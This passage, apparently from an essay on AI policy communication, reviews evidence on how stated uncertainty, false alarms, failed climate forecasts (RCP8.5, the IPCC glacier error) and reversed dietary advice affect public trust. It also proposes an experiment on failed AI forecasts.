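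Stanford researchers found a similar contrast in climate forecasts, as De Witte (2019) reports in *How uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility*. A nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults read that scientists expected the sea to rise by about 4 feet in a century. Adding a best case of 1 foot and a worst case of 7 feet raised the share of readers with high trust in the scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways", which lowered the share with high trust to 4.9 points below that of people who had read only the single estimate.

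People therefore seem to accept a forecaster who can say how wrong the forecast might be, but not one who says that nobody knows. This is a problem for AI documents, because a company can give a range of years for when AI will automate its research but can't put honest bounds on everything that might follow. If it left out the uncertainty it can't bound to protect its credibility, it would mislead its readers. Dries told Undark that the goal should be for scientists to be trustworthy, not for the public to trust them more, because trusting an untrustworthy source is harmful.

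Audiences also differ in how much they trust balanced messages. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared official messages written to persuade with balanced versions that gave risks as well as benefits, disclosed uncertainties and corrected likely misunderstandings. In the first experiment, 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a Covid vaccine trusted the balanced and persuasive vaccine messages about equally (d = 0.08 for the information and 0.09 for its producers, neither significant). In the second, 1,034 adults read about a proposed nuclear power plant. They trusted the balanced message (d = 0.17) and its producers (d = 0.20) somewhat more, but readers of the persuasive message supported the plant more.

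In both experiments, the gain in trust came mainly from people with neutral or negative views of vaccines or nuclear power. In the vaccine experiment, the most enthusiastic 14% of participants trusted the persuasive version slightly more. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, likewise expected admissions of doubt to reduce trust more among people who already agreed with the evidence. A campaign group that writes mainly for its supporters may therefore be trusted more when it is overconfident, while a government that also has to convince sceptics has more to gain from balance.

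Less encouragingly, The Microbiologist's recent *Changes in CDC communication undermine public trust in vaccines* reports that people who read vaccine messages emphasising uncertainty had less trust in the CDC, the main US public health agency. They also saw vaccines as riskier and were less willing to get them. Unlike the invented authorities in most experiments, the CDC already had a public position on vaccines. People may have taken its new doubts as a reversal, and the same could happen to an AI company that began to hedge after years of sounding certain.

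### Warnings that come to nothing

In the experiments so far, the outcome was usually worse than the forecaster had suggested. People who warn about AI face the opposite possibility, that the harm doesn't occur and the public stops listening. The best field evidence on this comes from tornado warnings in the United States. About three-quarters of them were false alarms in the early 2010s, so residents had many chances to lose trust in them.

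Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a higher share of warnings were false alarms, as one would expect if residents there had stopped taking shelter. Lost trust may be part of the reason. In a survey by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), people who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves.

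By contrast, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that neither a county's actual share of false alarms nor the number of tornado warnings it received predicted whether people in the south-eastern states would take protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio. People who thought there were more false alarms were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because those who pay most attention to tornadoes both notice the false alarms and act on the warnings.

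These findings are hard to reconcile. Casualties depend on what people did, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that a regression doesn't account for. In surveys, researchers can ask people about their reasons, but often have to rely on what people say they would do. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that warnings become less effective over time for hazards with many false alarms, but that agencies can reduce scepticism by being transparent.

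Repeated false alarms plausibly do some damage to trust, but ordinary people don't seem to keep an accurate record of them. Given this mixed evidence, a forecaster has less reason to keep quiet about improbable disasters than Roulston and Smith's 58% threshold for warnings suggests. But people may forgive false AI warnings less easily than false tornado warnings. Taking shelter takes an hour or so, whereas a pause in AI development could cost companies billions, and they would have good reason to remind people of a failed forecast.

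### An experiment on principles and failed forecasts

Most of these experiments used a short invented story and a single forecast from a stranger, and people learned the outcome within minutes. In real life, people may forget a forecast before it fails, or hear about the failure mainly from the forecaster's opponents. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* calls for more research on how people respond over longer periods. The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of a long run of failures, such as dietary advice that keeps changing or decades of apocalyptic climate predictions.

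None of these studies tested a policy document that pairs a principle with a forecast that fails. The closest work concerns scientists who give advice. In one experiment, 503 people read an interview with a scientist about further Covid vaccinations. The scientist said they wanted either to advocate or only to inform, and either mentioned uncertainty or didn't. Readers found the scientist more trustworthy when the interview mentioned uncertainty, and the size of this benefit didn't depend on the scientist's stated motive. But nothing the scientist said was later contradicted. *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* notes that theorists have also suggested that separating scientific claims from political ones would make trust in science less partisan. This doesn't establish whether the separation would keep a failed forecast from discrediting a principle.

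A researcher could test whether a failed forecast reduces trust by giving people a statement from an invented AI policy group that calls for independent testing of powerful models. One version would contain only that principle. Another would add a confident forecast, for example that AI will automate most AI research by the end of 2028. A third would instead give the forecast a 60% probability and state how to judge whether it came true. A fourth would call for testing only if a specified event, or tripwire, occurred. A month later, participants would read either that the automation had happened on time or that it was still far off. The researcher would measure trust in the group and support for independent testing before and after the news.

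People who read only the principle must also get the news, because slow progress might reduce support for testing simply by making AI seem less dangerous. That would be a reasonable change of mind, not a penalty for a wrong forecast. The penalty is the additional fall in support among people who had read the forecast. An 80% chance of detecting an additional fall of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 780 people for each combination of statement and news, or roughly 6,300 in total. Adjusting for each person's initial rating would reduce that number.

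If trust in the group fell but support for testing did not, the failed forecast would have harmed only the group's reputation. If support for testing fell as well, drafters would have a stronger reason to publish their principles and predictions separately. The researcher could then add a version in which the group says from the start that it would want independent testing even if automation took until 2040, to see whether that sentence is enough to keep support for testing from falling.

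## What did missed predictions do to the credibility of climate science?

Climate science offers a longer and more realistic test of how missed predictions affect credibility than invented stories about volcanoes and stocks. Scientists and campaigners have made public predictions about the climate for over fifty years, and opponents of climate policy often argue that the failed ones have destroyed the field's credibility. Their argument tends to lump together physical climate models, scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, and warnings that a catastrophe will happen by a certain date. The models have a good record, but the dated warnings have a terrible one. Many people read the scenarios as forecasts, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

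### How the physical models did

A climate model calculates how much the planet warms in response to greenhouse gases and other influences. Modellers have to assume how fast those influences will grow, so a model with the right physics will still give the wrong temperature if people burn more or less coal than assumed.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections made between 1970 and 2001 with observed temperatures up to 2017. Ten were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projection and observation included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

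They then corrected for the assumptions about emissions. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Dividing the warming by the increase in forcing, then multiplying by 3.7 (the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide), gives a measure of how sensitive the climate is. Suppose a model assumed that forcing would rise by 0.6 per decade and projected 0.3°C of warming per decade, but forcing actually rose by 0.4 and the planet warmed by 0.2°C. The model projected 50% too much warming, but its sensitivity matches that of the real climate, at 3.7 × 0.5, or 1.85°C per doubling, so the error came from the assumed emissions and not from the model's physics.

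After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections passed. One of the 14 was the middle of three scenarios that the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which they called "perhaps the most plausible." It had projected more warming than occurred because its forcings were too strong.

The correction also counted against some projections, so it was not just a way of excusing failures. One projection from 1970 matched the observed temperatures but failed once Hausfather and colleagues took the forcings into account. Several other models from the 1970s did well partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled out. They ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made them warm too quickly, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcings too low.

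The score of 14 is the better measure of whether climate scientists understand the climate, but a government planning flood defences in 1988 needed to know the actual temperature, so the score of 10 matters more for that purpose. Both scores cover only the global average temperature, and a good record on that doesn't guarantee good forecasts of crop failures or collapsing ecosystems.

### Warnings with a date

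Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 forecasts had passed, and all 48 had been wrong. About 43% of the 79 forecasts mentioned no uncertainty. The average time until the predicted catastrophe barely changed, from 22 years in forecasts made before 2000 to 21 years in later ones.

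A record of 48 failures out of 48 has a selection problem. Researchers can observe forecasts of extinction only when they fail, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one. They would find a 100% failure rate whether the danger had been negligible or we had been very lucky.

This defence only works for catastrophes that no one would survive to confirm. The then Prince Charles repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse", which plenty of people would have survived. When one of his deadlines expired, he set another. The biologist Paul Ehrlich described some of his predictions of environmental collapse as having "near certainty". Observers can fairly hold those failures against the forecasters, but not against climate science as a whole, because Rode and Fischbeck looked only for apocalyptic forecasts and so left out the ordinary ones that came true.

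Scientists also mentioned uncertainty more often than other forecasters did, in 81% of their forecasts compared with less than half. But the forecasts that didn't mention uncertainty had more search results, so the public was more likely to come across the overconfident ones. Scientists may therefore lose public trust because of other people's predictions.

Rode and Fischbeck think that a string of failed predictions can undermine trust in the underlying science. This is plausible, but their study measured the forecasts, not the public's reaction to them. They recommend that scientists regularly make smaller, shorter-term predictions with stated uncertainties, so that people can see how accurate the forecasters are before deciding whether to believe the big predictions.

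The best-known recent deadline began as a conditional statement. In October 2018 the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, found that limiting global warming to 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, would require cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Because 2030 was 12 years away, newspapers reported that we had 12 years to prevent a climate catastrophe. A few months later the American politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez spoke of the world ending in 12 years if people didn't address climate change.

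The IPCC had described what it would take to meet a target. Newspapers reported this as a deadline for avoiding disaster, and some of the public took it as the date of the disaster itself. Emissions did not fall rapidly after 2020, and climate scientists now regard some overshoot of 1.5°C as unavoidable. This is consistent with what the IPCC wrote, but anyone who remembers only "12 years" will probably count 2030 as another failed prediction.

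### The glaciers that were to vanish by 2035

The IPCC itself also published a mistaken forecast with a specific date. Its 2007 assessment said that if Himalayan glaciers kept receding at the present rate, the likelihood of them disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner is very high" (quoted in Raloff, *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error*). The next sentence contradicted this, saying that the glaciers' total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. An older estimate had given the year 2350 for a similar loss, so somebody may have mixed up the digits.

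The final report kept both sentences even though the ecologist David Saltz had pointed out the contradiction during review. "100,000? You just said it will disappear," he wrote, according to Scientific American.

In January 2010 the IPCC (2010) admitted that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, pointed out that the claim was in neither the summary for policymakers nor the overall synthesis report, and argued that it therefore wasn't central. The volume's technical summary did repeat part of the paragraph, though. The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The preface to its review, *Climate change assessments* (2010), notes that a Dutch government agency had examined the 2007 assessment and found its key conclusions unaffected.

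One bad paragraph in a 938-page volume caused this much trouble partly because of when the error became public. Two months earlier, emails stolen from climate scientists had been published in the Climategate affair, and the UN climate talks in Copenhagen had then ended in disappointment. Mike Hulme, a climate researcher, argued that these events let critics attack the IPCC openly and gave the glacier error its symbolic significance. He also noted that political advocates had long used the panel's findings to justify their own policies, and that the cry at Copenhagen was "As the science demands". When campaigners say that science demands a policy, opponents can attack the policy by finding a mistake in the science, even one that has no bearing on the policy.

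### How a worst case became "business as usual"

In 2011 researchers published four scenarios for climate modellers to use, called representative concentration pathways, or RCPs. The number in each name is the radiative forcing the scenario reaches in 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, described a world without climate policy in which annual carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use grows fivefold by the end of the century. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate was that this would warm the planet by 4.3°C by 2081–2100.

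McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that the scenario's designers placed it at about the 90th percentile of published "baseline" scenarios, which assume no climate policy. This means that about nine in ten of the scenarios modellers had chosen to publish were lower, not that it had a 10% chance of happening. The scenario didn't seem absurd at the time, since global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%.

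Many researchers described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", as though it would happen if governments did nothing. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Calling it that presented a projection as a forecast and exaggerated what climate policy could achieve. A policy that holds warming to 2°C prevents about 2.3°C of warming compared with RCP8.5, but only about 1.5°C compared with the average baseline of around 3.5°C.

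Critics objected to RCP8.5 long before it was retired. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that the return to coal it assumed was "exceptionally unlikely" and questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal. Hausfather and Peters wrote in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, but their growth then slowed, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, a much milder scenario.

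### The retirement of RCP8.5

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues formally retired SSP5-8.5, the direct successor to RCP8.5, when they presented seven new scenarios for the next generation of climate models in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wrote that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent trends in emissions.

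By "plausible" they mean having a non-negligible likelihood, which they admit is a subjective judgment. They give no probabilities for any scenario, because estimating them would take further judgments that many of their colleagues don't share. That is honest, but it leaves readers without the default forecast that "business as usual" once gave them. The researchers warn that their new medium scenario, which assumes governments keep their 2025 policies, should not be considered the "most likely" one. Without probabilities, many readers will probably treat it as a forecast anyway.

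The new scenarios also narrow the range at both ends. Hausfather (2026) calculates in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the highest now reaches 3.3°C in 2100, compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5, and the medium one reaches 2.9°C. At the low end, every scenario overshoots 1.5°C at some point.

On 16 May President Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on social media and claimed that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its own projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Several newspapers repeated the claim. The IPCC had made no such admission. As McSweeney and colleagues point out, it doesn't produce or own the scenarios. A scenario that nobody offered as a forecast also can't be wrong in the way Trump meant. Trump had been more accurate a year earlier, in an executive order that described RCP8.5 as a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions and criticized federal agencies for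 using it misleadingly. Many climate scientists had made similar complaints about their own colleagues.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster replied that RCP8.5 had never been likely and that the world had also made real progress. They compared the new medium scenario with the average of the old baselines and estimated that policy and technology have lowered expected warming in 2100 by about 0.7°C. The old worst case is about 1.7°C warmer than the medium scenario, so by their estimate nearly 60% of the apparent improvement comes from no longer using an extreme scenario as the baseline.

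This concedes a good deal to critics who say that RCP8.5 was never plausible. The three authors also grant that a tripling of emissions "may never have been particularly plausible", though they think a doubling was. Chris Smith, who helped write the new scenarios, told the climate news site Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 wasn't implausible in 2010 but that the world has since made it so. This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows how much coal people would have burned without subsidies for solar power and decades of climate policy. Warnings about high emissions may look wrong now partly because they encouraged some of those policies.

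The argument for limiting warming still held after the worst-case scenario was dropped. Hausfather and Peters had written in 2020 that the need to limit warming "does not depend on having a 5C counterpoint", and they could quote this in 2026 without changing their position on climate policy. The risks at any given level of warming also look worse than they did in earlier IPCC assessments. Warming doesn't stop in 2100, and in the new high scenario it reaches roughly the old worst-case temperatures by around 2150.

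Some decisions did depend on the worst case, however. A sea wall that is only worth building if the planet warms by more than 4°C this century is now harder to justify. The temperature target has also changed. The 2020 article called for limiting warming to 1.5°C. When its authors quoted that sentence in 2026, they replaced the figure with "well below 2C", explaining in a footnote that "that ship has unfortunately sailed". The value behind a target may not depend on a forecast, but setting a specific number usually means assuming that people can still achieve it.

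### Did the failures reduce trust?

Americans' trust in climate scientists has fallen, mostly among Republicans. Resources for the Future's *Partisan Views* (2024) reports on surveys that have asked since 2006 how much Americans trust scientists who study the environment. In 2024, 88% of Democrats, 65% of independents and 43% of Republicans trusted them at least a moderate amount. The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 31 percentage points in 2020 to 45 in 2024. Among all Americans, trust fell from 75% to 67% over the same period, according to Stanford University research cited by The Japan Times (2024).

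Failed predictions may not be the main reason Republicans lost trust in climate science, since Democrats lived through the same expired deadlines and their opinions on climate change barely moved between 2020 and 2024. Republicans also lost trust in scientists in general. APS News (2024), citing Pew Research Center surveys, reports that the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85% in April 2020 to 66% in October 2024, while the share of Democrats fell from 91% to 88%.

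| Whom people were asked about | Gap between parties, 2020 | Gap between parties, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists in general | 6 points | 22 points | +16 |
| Scientists who study the environment | 31 points | 45 points | +14 |

The two surveys asked different questions, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, the gap for climate scientists grew no faster than the gap for scientists in general. Republicans probably lost trust after 2020 more because of the pandemic, or politics more broadly, than because of climate forecasts.

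The table also shows that the gap for climate scientists was already five times as large in 2020. Failed predictions could have contributed, but so could several other things. The pollster Anthony Leiserowitz told Axios (2018) that the share of Republicans who believed climate change was happening peaked in 2008, when their presidential candidate, John McCain, was a "climate champion", and had dropped 14% by 2010. Gallup's editor-in-chief, Frank Newport, added that most people can't work through the scientific literature and so look to thought leaders. The IPCC admitted the glacier error only in January 2010, too late to explain most of the drop.

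The study *Climategate, Public Opinion, and The Loss of Trust* also considers the recession, a new president and Congress, less media coverage and unusual winter weather as reasons public understanding of climate change declined in those years. It found that Americans still trusted scientists more than any other source of information about global warming. Fifty years ago, Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did, according to *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026). The parties have since switched places, while overall trust has stayed fairly stable. This pattern would be odd if the public were mainly reacting to the accuracy of scientists' predictions.

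People's education seems to matter much less than their party. The Pew Research Center's *Americans continue to have doubts about climate scientists’ understanding of climate change* (2023) found that 72% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree thought climate scientists understand very well whether climate change is happening, compared with 36% of Democrats with no more than a high school education. Among Republicans, the figures were 13% and 10%. Either educated Republicans hadn't looked up how well the models had done, or the results didn't persuade them.

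None of this shows that failed predictions are harmless. Their effect is hard to separate from that of party leaders, because leaders cite the failures. A Republican who trusts scientists less after reading Trump's post, for example, has responded to both. The polls can't be used to estimate how many people did, since the latest date from October 2024, before the post. To isolate the effect of a failed forecast, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after it made the news and find out who had heard about it, from whom, and in what form.

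### What policy neutrality protected

The IPCC requires its reports to be relevant to policy but does not allow them to prescribe it, a rule that could in principle have limited the damage. For example, governments adopted the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement and asked the panel what it would take to meet it. The panel's 2018 report described the necessary cuts in emissions but did not tell governments to make them.

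Because the IPCC has a rule against recommending policies, it had no recommendation to withdraw when scientists retired RCP8.5, and it did not have to defend the 1.5°C goal when overshoot became unavoidable. The rule also made the 2007 assessment easier to check after the glacier error, since reviewers could test its findings without judging any policy.

But policy neutrality can't prevent factual mistakes. The glacier paragraph recommended nothing and was still wrong. The rule also doesn't bind anyone outside the panel. Campaigners could say that science required their policies, newspapers could turn a conditional finding into a 12-year deadline, and a president could blame the IPCC for a scenario it didn't write. The panel's authors can also advocate policies in their own names, and the public may not notice when a scientist is speaking only as a citizen.

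Many Republicans evidently don't see climate scientists as neutral. In Pew's 2023 survey, 49% of Republicans, and 60% of conservative Republicans, thought climate scientists had too much influence on policy debates, while three-quarters of Democrats thought they had too little. Trust might have fallen further if the IPCC had openly recommended policies, but there is no similar panel that does recommend them to compare it with. If the IPCC gave up its neutrality, it would please many of the people who already trust it and confirm the suspicions of many who don't.

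## What did reversed advice do to the credibility of nutrition science?

Nutrition scientists' mistakes have mostly been about cause and effect, as they have rarely made dated predictions. The mistaken claim was usually part of a piece of advice. "Eat no more than 300 mg of cholesterol a day" is an instruction, but it only makes sense if eating more than that harms people. When researchers lose confidence in the causal claim, officials have to change the advice, and the public sees experts change their minds about foods such as eggs.

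Nutrition is therefore a poor guide to what happens if a forecast of powerful AI by 2027 fails, but a better guide to what happens when someone revises the causal beliefs inside an if-then commitment, as Anthropic did when it downgraded its tripwire for self-copying models in 2024. Even in the second case the comparison is limited, because people eat every day and hear dietary advice from dozens of sources, while few read AI safety policies. Nutrition researchers can also keep counting heart attacks for decades, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

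### Cholesterol and total fat

The US government revises its Dietary Guidelines for Americans every five years, after a committee of outside experts reviews the evidence. The 2010 edition set a daily limit of 300 mg of cholesterol, about the amount in one and a half large eggs. In February 2015 the committee proposed dropping the limit because it found no appreciable link between the cholesterol people eat and the cholesterol in their blood.

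According to CNN (2015), this proposal was on page 91 of a 572-page report, and the stir over it began with one bullet point on one of thousands of slides. ACP Internist's *Guidelines diminish cholesterol worries* (2015) warned doctors that the proposal had overshadowed the rest of the report and that patients would ask why expert opinion keeps changing.

The final advice changed less than the news suggested. In the *2015–2020 Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2015), the US health and agriculture departments (HHS and USDA) left out the 300 mg daily limit because they lacked adequate evidence for any particular number. They still told people to eat "as little dietary cholesterol as possible" within a healthy diet, which sounds stricter than 300 mg. Their main sample diet contained about 100 to 300 mg a day, depending on calories, and the average American already ate only about 270 mg.

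The advice on total fat changed more substantially. In 1990 the guidelines told Americans to get at most 30% of their calories from fat, but by 2005 they recommended 20% to 35% for adults. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, women advised to eat less fat did not have significantly less heart disease, and this result, reported in 2006, supported the change. In 2015 HHS and USDA wrote that replacing fat with carbohydrates is not associated with a lower risk of cardiovascular disease. They also found "strong and consistent evidence" that replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat lowers the risk of heart attacks. The older advice had combined a claim about saturated fat with a claim about all fat, and only the first held up. People who had replaced butter with low-fat biscuits had followed the advice on total fat, but their hearts probably didn't benefit.

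Shortly before the 2015 edition came out, Congress for the first time ordered the National Academies to review how the guidelines are made. Congress was worried about the quality of the evidence and about "extraneous factors" in the committee's report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*.

### The guidelines of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, HHS and USDA published the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*. Their secretaries introduced it as the most significant reset of federal nutrition policy in the country's history, but several of the main limits stayed the same.

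| Topic | Earlier advice | Advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated fat | At most 10% of calories | Unchanged |
| Sodium | Under 2,300 mg a day | Unchanged |
| Dairy | Fat-free or low-fat | Full-fat |
| Protein, per kg of body weight | At least 0.8 g a day | 1.2–1.6 g a day |
| Added sugar | Under 10% of calories | At most 10 g per meal |
| Alcohol | At most two drinks a day for men, one for women | "Consume less" |

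The departments also listed butter and beef tallow as options for cooking, which makes it hard to keep saturated fat within the limit of 10% of calories. On a 2,000-calorie diet, that is 200 calories, or about 22 g. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030* calculates that the three recommended servings of dairy contain 17 g if they are full-fat. A tablespoon of butter adds 7 g, which exceeds the limit even without meat. With olive oil instead of butter, the total is 19 g, but a four-ounce sirloin steak adds about 5 g and also puts it over the limit. The American College of Cardiology's *How Do the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines For Americans Measure Up* (2026) also concludes that people who eat the suggested animal protein and fats will exceed 10%.

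The departments had also become less sure of the evidence behind the 10% limit on saturated fat. In 2015 they called the evidence for replacing saturated fat strong, but in 2026 they wrote that more research was needed to determine which fats are best for long-term health. A reader can't tell whether officials kept the limit because they still believe the causal claim or because dropping the limit would have caused trouble.

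Nutrition bodies objected to the process as well as the content. The American Society for Nutrition's *ASN seeks transparency on the scientific process behind the new Dietary Guidelines* (2026) supports the broad eating pattern in the new edition but warns that departing from the established review undermines confidence in both the guidelines and nutrition science. The expert committee had spent about two years on its review, posted its methods publicly and held seven public meetings. The government then rejected 30 of the committee's 56 recommendations, according to the consumer advocacy group CSPI, and commissioned new reviews without public meetings. CSPI found that seven of their nine authors had ties to the meat, dairy or protein supplement industries. The Society also complained that the government had departed from the trust-building steps that the National Academies recommended in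 2017 after a review ordered by Congress.

HHS and USDA defended themselves in *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* by saying that the committee had looked at the evidence "through a health equity lens". CSPI replied that the new reviewers had assumed minimally processed foods to be healthy, and had demanded strong causal evidence only for advice against foods like butter and red meat. This is a dispute about inductive risk, since any reviewer has to decide where the burden of proof lies for a food like butter. The committee had at least published its methods in advance, so outsiders could see where it had put that burden and object.

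### What contradictory advice does to readers

In February 2018, researchers tested whether contradictory news stories make people more confused about nutrition and more hostile to it. They recruited 1,001 Americans online and analysed the answers of 901, after excluding people who spent ten seconds or less on an article or did not consent to the use of their data. Some participants read one article criticising low-fat diets and another criticising low-carbohydrate diets. Others read two articles criticising the same diet. The rest read either nothing or two articles on the dangers of smoking and sunburn.

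Everyone then used five-point scales to rate how much they agreed with a series of statements. Some statements measured confusion, and others measured "backlash", a negative feeling towards dietary science and advice. One backlash statement was that dietary recommendations should be taken with a grain of salt.

| What people read | Confusion | Backlash |
|---|---|---|
| One article against each diet | 3.15 | 2.93 |
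| Two articles against low-fat diets | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Two articles against low-carbohydrate diets | 2.64 | 2.80 |
| Nothing | 2.45 | 2.63 |
| Articles on smoking and sun | 2.17 | 2.50 |

Compared with reading nothing, reading the contradictory articles raised confusion by 0.70 points (about three-quarters of a standard deviation) and backlash by 0.30 points (about half a standard deviation). The contradiction seems to have caused some of the confusion, because confusion was clearly lower among people who read articles that agreed.

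The evidence on backlash is weaker. Two articles that both criticised low-fat diets raised backlash by 0.25 points, nearly as much as the contradictory pair, and the confidence intervals overlap. Any bad news about a diet may be enough to annoy people, or the articles may have annoyed readers by contradicting the familiar official advice, decades old, to eat less fat. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also measured reactions within minutes, and its participants were not a representative sample of Americans.

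A larger experiment tested for damage that lasts longer and spreads to other subjects. *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information* (Rothman, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 2,716 American adults in three waves. Twice within a month, participants saw news stories and social media posts about six health topics, including mammograms and carbohydrates. In the control half of the design, the same stories and posts showed no conflict between experts. At least a week later, according to Medical Xpress' *Prior exposure to conflicting health information reduces receptivity* (2021), everyone rated real advertisements for fruit and vegetables, exercise and bowel cancer screening, which are subjects on which experts agree.

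People who had seen the conflict resisted these advertisements more and had a lower opinion of the behaviours in them. This is the most worrying result in the field, because it suggests that disagreement about carbohydrates can make people less receptive to cancer screening. But with two equal groups, a sample of this size can usually detect a difference as small as about a tenth of a standard deviation, so a statistically significant effect could still be too small to matter much. The researchers' modelling attributed the effect to backlash. That explanation is plausible but less certain than the effect itself, because they randomly assigned the stories but not the backlash.

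In one survey, however, people who reported seeing more conflicting health information were more inclined to follow health advice, perhaps because people who care about their health notice both the conflicting information and the advice.

The contradictions in these experiments came from news stories. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) instead studied authorities that reversed their own advice, as health officials did on masks during the Covid pandemic. They gave 300 Canadians and Americans summaries that stressed either how the guidance had changed or how it had stayed the same. Readers of the summaries that stressed change rated health authorities' expertise 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale and their trustworthiness 0.31 points lower, though the difference in trustworthiness was not quite significant.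 Canadians also became less willing to download a contact-tracing app, but Americans did not, and neither group became less willing to be vaccinated.

In a second study with 1,399 Americans, some participants first read a short explanation that guidance changes because officials rely on the best available evidence, which keeps improving. The reminders of changed advice did no harm among these participants. An organisation that expects to revise its advice could therefore take the simple precaution of explaining in advance why advice changes. However, the participants read the explanation just before the reminders, and a real audience might have forgotten it by the time the advice changed.

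### Trust in the guidelines

The Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future's *Opinions of the Upcoming Dietary Guidelines* (2025) reports on a survey of 1,090 American adults, commissioned two months before the 2026 guidelines came out. Only 5% chose government guidance as the source they trusted most on healthy eating. Half chose their doctor or another health care provider, and 20% chose family and friends.

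The 5% is limited evidence about trust in the guidelines because people could choose only one source. Someone who trusts the guidelines a good deal but trusts their doctor more would count among the other 95%, and the doctor may be repeating the guidelines. A single survey also can't show whether trust fell after the cholesterol limit disappeared. Many Americans may not know which official limits have changed, since 72% had heard little or nothing about the guidelines in the past year.

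Respondents cared more about how officials arrive at the advice. About 71% thought the food industry had at least a moderate influence on the guidelines. The researchers also asked people to imagine that the expert committee recommended more beans and less red meat, but that the government left this out. 45% said they would trust the guidelines less, 15% said more, and 39% said it would make no difference. Anderson points out in *Who Do Americans Trust for Nutrition Advice?* that the government did leave it out two months later. People's guesses about their own future trust are unreliable, and the researchers mentioned in the question that the advice was meant to improve Americans' health, which may have encouraged disapproval. Still, the answers suggest that overruling the experts can reduce trust even if the experts haven't changed their minds.

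### GRADE and the red meat dispute

Medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE to separate their evidence from their advice. A panel rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low, and the panel adjusts the rating for problems such as inconsistent results. It separately decides whether to make a strong or weak recommendation, based on the size of the benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence and what people value. A weak recommendation means that well-informed people could reasonably choose differently. In exceptional cases, such as a possible catastrophe, a panel can make a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence. By the same logic, someone could rate the certainty of the evidence on extinction from AI as low and still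 strongly recommend precautions.

In *Unprocessed red meat and processed meat consumption*, Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues (2019) reported recommendations that a panel of 14 people from seven countries had made using GRADE. The panel suggested that adults continue eating as much unprocessed red meat and processed meat as they do now, and labelled both suggestions "weak recommendation, low-certainty evidence". Eleven members voted for continuing, while the other three, who had seen the same evidence, favoured a weak recommendation to eat less.

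The labels let a reader see several separate points to dispute, including the rating of the evidence. In 2015 HHS and USDA had also relied mostly on observational studies, and had rated as "strong" the evidence linking diets lower in meat to less heart disease. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had found "sufficient" evidence that processed meat causes bowel cancer. *The 2018 Revision of Italian Dietary Guidelines* explains that Italian officials limited red meat to one 100 g portion a week partly because of that agency's findings. However, the agency was judging whether meat can cause cancer at all, while Johnston's panel wanted to know how much difference eating less would make.

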